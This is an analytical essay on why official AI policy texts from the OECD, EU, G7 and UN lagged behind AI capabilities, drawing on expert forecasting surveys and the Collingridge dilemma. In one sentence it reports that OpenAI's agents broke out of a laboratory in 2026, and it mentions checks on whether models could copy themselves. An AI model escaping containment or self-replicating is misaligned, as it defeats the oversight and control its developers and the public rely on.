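A document can be out of date when it is published because gathering evidence and publishing it take time. The delay was about four months for the OECD's 2026 paper on paths to 2030 and about seven months for its capability indicators. The British scenarios for 2030 described the AI of October 2023 and came out in full 18 months later. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in 18 months.

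Officials also depend on academic research, which trails the technology too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It compared the models in these papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an Epoch AI index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

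The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full stated when the tests took place, so they had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model that had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general, which is more worrying for officials because someone who reads only the abstract may take an old or cheap model's failure for a limit of the technology. Gringras and Salahshoor did not examine whether governments cite these papers, and they did not rerun the tests on better models.

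### The 27% of jobs at high risk

Estimates can keep circulating long after their evidence is out of date. On 8 September 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted a draft resolution on AI and work. Karamanli (2026) presented it with an explanatory memorandum in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*. According to the draft, AI "has the potential to become a general-purpose technology". Economists use that term for technologies such as electricity that spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

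The OECD had been less hesitant three years earlier. Green (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of the OECD's annual employment report, wrote that AI "can be considered a general purpose technology". The committee's caution probably comes from OECD (2025), a study of generative AI released on 27 June that year, since Karamanli cites it for the same claim about generative AI. The committee applied the claim to AI as a whole. The wording is defensible, because a technology may be highly capable before most firms have adopted it. But Karamanli also dates the release of generative AI to 2023, which is after ChatGPT's release and almost three years after GPT-3's.

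Karamanli's draft also repeats a figure from the OECD's 2023 employment report, that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for 27% of employment. When the report came out that July, the OECD's *Job markets remain tight though inflation is hitting real wages* (2023) presented the 27% as "taking the effect of AI into account". The figure comes from Lassébie and Quintini's *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), which became available on 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT. Lassébie and Quintini had surveyed AI experts in 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and used employment figures from 2019.

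The experts rated how easily machines could take over 98 skills and abilities. Lassébie and Quintini then gave each occupation a risk score:

r = Σ(w · a) / Σw

Here a is the experts' average rating for a skill, w is the skill's importance in the occupation, and the sum runs over all the skills the occupation uses. The ratings covered robots and other machines as well as AI. The "highest risk" occupations are the quarter with the highest scores, and they employ 27% of workers.

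The 27% figure is almost useless for tracking AI because a quarter of occupations will always be in the top quarter, however capable machines become. If every score doubled, the same jobs would be at the top and the figure would still be 27%. If AI overtook people in office work but not on building sites, different jobs would enter the group, but its share of employment would probably stay near a quarter. The figure depends mainly on how many people work in the selected occupations, and it does not mean that machines could do 27% of jobs.

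Press reports added to the confusion. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the highest-risk jobs were those using more than 25 of the 100 skills that experts considered easy to automate. Under that definition, the share of jobs at highest risk could rise as AI improved. But the definition is hard to reconcile with the abstract by Lassébie and Quintini, who found that only 18 to 27% of the skills in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable. That 27% is a share of skills, not of jobs, and they concluded from it that these jobs would change but not disappear.

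The figure also seems inconsistent with the rest of the committee's draft. Lassébie and Quintini found the highest risk in jobs such as construction, farming and fishing, and the lowest in highly skilled ones. Two paragraphs before the 27% figure, the committee lists agriculture and construction among the sectors that may be less exposed to AI. These statements can both be true, because the first covers all automation and the second covers only AI. The draft does not explain this, and a member of parliament could easily read the 27% as the share of jobs that AI threatens.

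Green had advised caution about the chapter's separate measure of exposure to AI, because it was based on progress between 2010 and 2015, before ChatGPT. Early estimates that took language models into account still found that highly paid, highly educated workers were the most exposed. The numbers were later repeated without the warning about dates. Karamanli also reports in the present tense that three in five workers in manufacturing and finance worry about losing their jobs to AI within ten years, although the OECD surveyed them before ChatGPT was released.

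Other parts of the memorandum are more current. For AI's contribution to American productivity, Karamanli gives the OECD's 2024 estimate of 0.4 to 0.9% a year and its 2026 update, which has a more optimistic scenario of 1.2%. The OECD revised the estimate as AI improved and more firms adopted it. For the share of jobs at high risk, Karamanli had only the 2023 figure.

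## Whether these documents were forecasts, and why they changed when they did

Counting the months between an advance in AI and an official text assumes that the drafters were trying to keep up with the technology. Some of them would say they were instead agreeing on how people should behave whatever AI turned out to be, so nobody should judge the text as a prediction.

### A definition as a bet

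The argument for reading the texts as forecasts starts with the OECD's aim of writing a lasting standard. The background note to its Recommendation says the OECD wanted one that could "stand the test of time". Anyone who writes a definition to last has to guess which features of its subject will stay the same. In 2019 governments guessed that people would keep setting the objectives of AI systems, and that "predictions, recommendations or decisions" would still describe the outputs well enough. They gave no date, but they learned the guess was wrong when they had to amend the text.

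The objection to reading these documents as forecasts is that governments were settling values, and chose technology-neutral wording so that it would hold whatever engineers built. The OECD (2024) explains in its memorandum that the definition establishes what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". Similarly, a town council that bans vehicles from a park has to decide whether the ban covers electric scooters when they arrive, but it hasn't made a forecasting error.

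The phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD's Council deleted in 2023, is a good test because it looks like a failed forecast. But it was already inaccurate when ministers adopted it in May 2019. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 three months earlier, and nobody had given GPT-2 the objective of learning to translate. The phrase was therefore a bad description of the AI of its day, not a bad prediction. The objection holds up fairly well here too, because a lawyer could still have shown that the old definition covered chatbots.

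The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act is much easier to read as a forecast. The Commission tied a company's duties to the intended purpose of its system, which made sense only if sellers would know the purpose of most risky systems. It also asked for the power to update its list of AI techniques, so it assumed that any surprise would come from new ones. General-purpose models, which developers built with a technique already on the list, proved it wrong. Companies would have planned their spending around this scheme, and lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before it became law.

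Lawmakers kept most of the Commission's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list rests mostly on judgments about which decisions matter to people's lives. Only the parts of the proposal that depended on how AI works were implied forecasts, and they became outdated faster.

### Which statements anyone could score

An implied forecast can fail, but nobody can say by how much. To score a forecast properly, one needs an event that clearly happens or doesn't, a date and a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

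B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the example of his own 7% forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, so his Brier score for that forecast is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. One bad score proves little, since events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen. Scores over a hundred forecasts show whether events that someone gives a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time, a property forecasters call calibration.

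The table applies this standard to official statements about the future of AI.

| Statement | Date | Measure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD preamble, 2019: AI will increasingly transform societies | None | None | "likely" |
| UN advisory body, 2024: generative AI will have transformative effects | This decade | None | None |
| UN survey on opportunities, 2024: AI will have a major impact on the economy | A year chosen by each expert | "Major impact" | 50% |
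| Interim scientific report, 2024: training compute will grow 40 to 100 times if trends continue | End of 2026 | Operations | None |
| OECD panel, 2021 and 2022: AI will be able to answer all the harder PIAAC questions | 2026 | Share of questions | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026: four paths for AI | 2030 | Task length and nine ratings | Deliberately none |

None of these statements combines a date, a clear measure and a probability. The compute projection and the PIAAC forecasts come closest, and anyone could check them by estimating the compute or running the test. Hobbs and colleagues left out probabilities because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress to 2030. But a forecaster can use numbers to express low confidence, for example by giving each of the four paths a 25% probability.

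### What is lost without scores

A scenario can contain checkable statements. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American research group, published *AI 2027*, a story about AI progress with figures for benchmarks and company revenue. Ten months later Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the figures for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the predicted quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the scenario's descriptions of the AI landscape were on schedule. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published the figures beforehand, so anyone else could repeat the comparison.

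Nobody can do this for the British or OECD scenarios, so officials learn less from being wrong. If a ministry consults twenty experts and publishes only that their views "varied", it can't find out five years later which of them to consult again. It also can't tell whether its advisers are usually too cautious or too excitable.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It still advises governments to use forecasts as if they were scenarios, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. An official also can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a particular policy would raise or lower the figure.

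This is a good argument for writing scenarios, but it doesn't explain why officials should write only scenarios. A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each possible future, and that decision implies rough probabilities even if no one writes them down. Sarma and colleagues partly accept this, because they also want governments to set triggers, which are observable events that would force a rethink. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Two months after their report, the British government's science advisers cited early signs of something similar in coding. The UN advisory body named no such event when it left open the idea of a new agency.

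### Five explanations for the timing

**Public attention.** The G7 is the strongest evidence that ChatGPT's release determined when these bodies acted. Its leaders had not asked for rules on generative AI in the three years after GPT-3, but they took up the subject within six months of ChatGPT's release and had a code of conduct within eleven. The strongest counterexample is the EU, whose ambassadors approved their position on general-purpose systems 12 days before the release, after a year of drafting. Public attention also can't explain the G20's record, since its citizens were using ChatGPT too.

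**Fixed review dates** don't seem to explain why these documents changed when they did. The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, when its five-year report was due, but it had already changed its definition of AI. It did so because member countries saw what the OECD calls "a timely opportunity" while the EU and Japan were writing their own rules. The G7 also promised to review its code as technology changed, but has not amended it.

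A shortage of technical staff could explain the G7's timing but not the OECD's. The G7 has no permanent staff, and it probably borrowed its list of dangers from commitments that the American government had negotiated with AI companies. That fits the idea that governments could write about capabilities only once someone had explained them. The OECD, however, launched an online observatory on AI policy and a network of outside experts in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. Its education staff asked computer scientists to rate AI in December 2021, so the OECD had expert opinion on language models almost two years before its Council added "content" to the definition of AI. It seems to have lacked a way to get that opinion to the committee that wrote the definition.

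**Bargaining among members.** If negotiation causes delay, larger and more divided groups should be slower. The G20 fits this well, because its leaders reaffirmed their 2019 principles in New Delhi two days after G7 ministers had published draft rules for developers. The General Assembly doesn't. It has almost ten times as many members as the G20, yet it encouraged labels for AI-generated content in March 2024, six weeks before the OECD's 38 members revised their principles. Bargaining probably explains the vagueness of a text better than its timing, because states can agree quickly on wording that requires little of them.

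Some bodies may have left their texts unchanged because they had written them to outlast changes in technology. UNESCO avoided a formal definition in 2021, and its description of AI still covers chatbots. The OECD had the same aim but rewrote its definition after four and a half years. EU lawmakers, by contrast, ended up tying duties to 10^25 training operations, a figure that reflected the models of 2023.

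These explanations apply to different decisions. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, the OECD would still have reviewed its principles by May 2024, and EU governments would still have reached the same position in 2022. The G7 would probably not have started its work on generative AI in May 2023, and the UN might not have set up its advisory body that October. This is guesswork, but it suggests that ChatGPT mattered most where nobody had started drafting.

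### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars had theories about slow regulation long before generative AI. *Collingridge dilemma*, an online encyclopaedia entry, describes the pacing problem as the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and two colleagues used the term in the subtitle of a book they edited in 2011. Marchant attributed the gap to laws that tend to treat technology as static, and to legislatures, regulators and courts that are getting slower to adjust.

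The AI Act, which relies on intended purpose, is a clear example of a law built on a fixed picture of the technology. So is the American legal definition of AI, which keeps the OECD's 2019 wording until Congress changes it. The claim that institutions are slowing down fits less well. It is true of the Act's high-risk rules, which lawmakers postponed because the technical standards were late, but G7 governments wrote their code in five months, and Chinese regulators went from a draft to final rules on generative AI in three.

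David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The social control of technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what the harms are or will be and be able to change the technology, but they rarely have both the knowledge and the ability at once. While change is easy, "the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

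The EU's exemption for research and testing fits this pattern closely. Negotiators could have narrowed it with a few words in 2021, when no AI system had broken out of a laboratory. By the time OpenAI's agents did so in 2026, the exemption was in a law that the Commission, Parliament and national ministers could only amend together. The OECD's definition also fits, now that it is in the AI Act and a treaty.

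Other cases don't fit, because somebody did foresee the need early. In 2021, UNESCO's members wrote about AI that imitates people, and the British government wrote about non-aligned general intelligence. Neither followed up with binding rules while few people were using such systems. Collingridge could reply that these warnings were too vague to act on because they didn't make clear what to require of companies. That is a fair description of the British warning, but UNESCO's request that people be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine was specific enough to put into a law.

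Collingridge doubted that better prediction was the answer. He wanted decisions that people could easily reverse or correct, and studied how competition, long lead times and scale make a technology hard to change. President Biden's reporting rule for large models was highly reversible because a president could create or end it with a signature, and President Trump ended it in January 2025. Reversible rules are easier to fix, but they are also easier to abandon before anyone finds out whether they work.

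### Behind the experts, or along with them

Institutions could reasonably argue that the experts were surprised too. Surveys of AI researchers provide some records of what experts expected that help test this argument.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They received 738 responses in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and 2,778 in October 2023. Their main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption by companies, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

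Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's answers, giving the probability that the milestone would arrive by year t, and then averaged the curves of all n people:

F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t)

The date in the headlines is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, the midpoint of the group's averaged opinion. Individual answers varied enormously. The table also includes the team's earlier survey from 2016 and a late 2019 survey by a different group, which asked about "every or almost every" task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the findings of the 2019 survey.

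| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2047 |

The researchers' forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, although OpenAI published GPT-2 and GPT-3 in that period. It moved by 13 years in the next 15 months. Some of the people surveyed in 2016 answered again in 2019, and their date went from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Governments rewrote their texts in the same months that researchers revised their dates, so the institutions' views on the long-term future of AI changed along with the profession's.

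The dates deserve little trust. Half the participants in 2023 named the year in which a milestone would have a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. Those asked the first way expected human-level AI in 17 years and those asked the second way expected it in 34, so the wording of the question affected the answers more than the events of 2023 did. Participants also expected all occupations to be automated in 2116, about 70 years after machines could do every task, though the two milestones are nearly the same. The shift in forecasts is still real, because Grace and colleagues found a significant change when they compared only people who had answered in the first format.

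Experts understood what AI could already do better than governments did. The OECD's panel rated AI much higher on literacy in 2021 than in 2016, while the official texts of those years mostly described software that sorts and scores. In 2021, a specialist could have given an official a good account of what GPT-3 could do, but the profession soon abandoned the dates it was then giving for when AI would match people.

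### The forecasters of 2025 and 2026

Since then, most experts have underestimated AI. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI did it 21 months after the survey. The median estimate in October 2023 had been about 2050, so the later forecast was slightly further off.

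Professional forecasters did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records on other subjects. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median member of each group expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of between three and four hours 80% of the time. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

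Todd scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to 18 months. British officials warned in 2023 that people expecting general AI soon often had a commercial interest in it. This was true, but those people's forecasts were better than most. Todd's method favours them, though, because progress was unusually fast during those 18 months, and the boldest forecasters would score worse over a slow period.

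There are exceptions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. That sample was unusual, since half of the forecasters expected AI to match people by 2030. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment.

The AI Futures Project, a closely watched forecasting group, revised its timelines again in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. By November, the group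 expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

The reason was an estimate from METR that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028.

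Specialist AI forecasters therefore had to revise their expectations within a single quarter, and it would be unreasonable to expect an OECD committee to have done better. But the forecasters published numbers, saw that they were wrong and changed them within weeks, whereas the next report on the OECD Recommendation is not due until 2029. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, almost all the foreign policy experts surveyed agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

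### Whether some delay is useful

A government that waits can see which feature of a technology matters before regulating it. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 proposal by early 2022, the Act would have listed AI techniques and tied duties to intended purpose. A company with a general language model would have had almost no obligations, and lawmakers would have had to reopen a law that businesses had just begun to follow. China's regulators made a similar mistake in April 2023, when their draft rules required accuracy that no language model could guarantee.

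However, the Chinese regulators fixed their mistake in three months, because they had published a draft and could still change it. Early mistakes do little damage when they are easy to correct, which is close to Collingridge's argument. Starting early also meant that EU lawmakers already had a bill to amend when ChatGPT arrived. They could add rules for general-purpose models within a year, while the US Congress had no comparable bill.

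Waiting also helps only if somebody gathers evidence in the meantime. Governments had 30 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT when a capable language model existed but few people depended on it. Some asked experts about such models, but the British government did not set up its institute for testing them until November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust policies on work once they observe effects such as job losses, but should base safety and security measures on what AI becomes able to do. By that standard, the OECD lost little by adding only a few words on jobs in 2024, since large effects on employment had still not appeared two years later. The exemption for research and testing in the EU's AI Act was a more serious error. Lawmakers could have revisited it in 2023, when the G7 was already asking developers to check whether their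 models could copy themselves, a danger that can arise before a model goes on sale.
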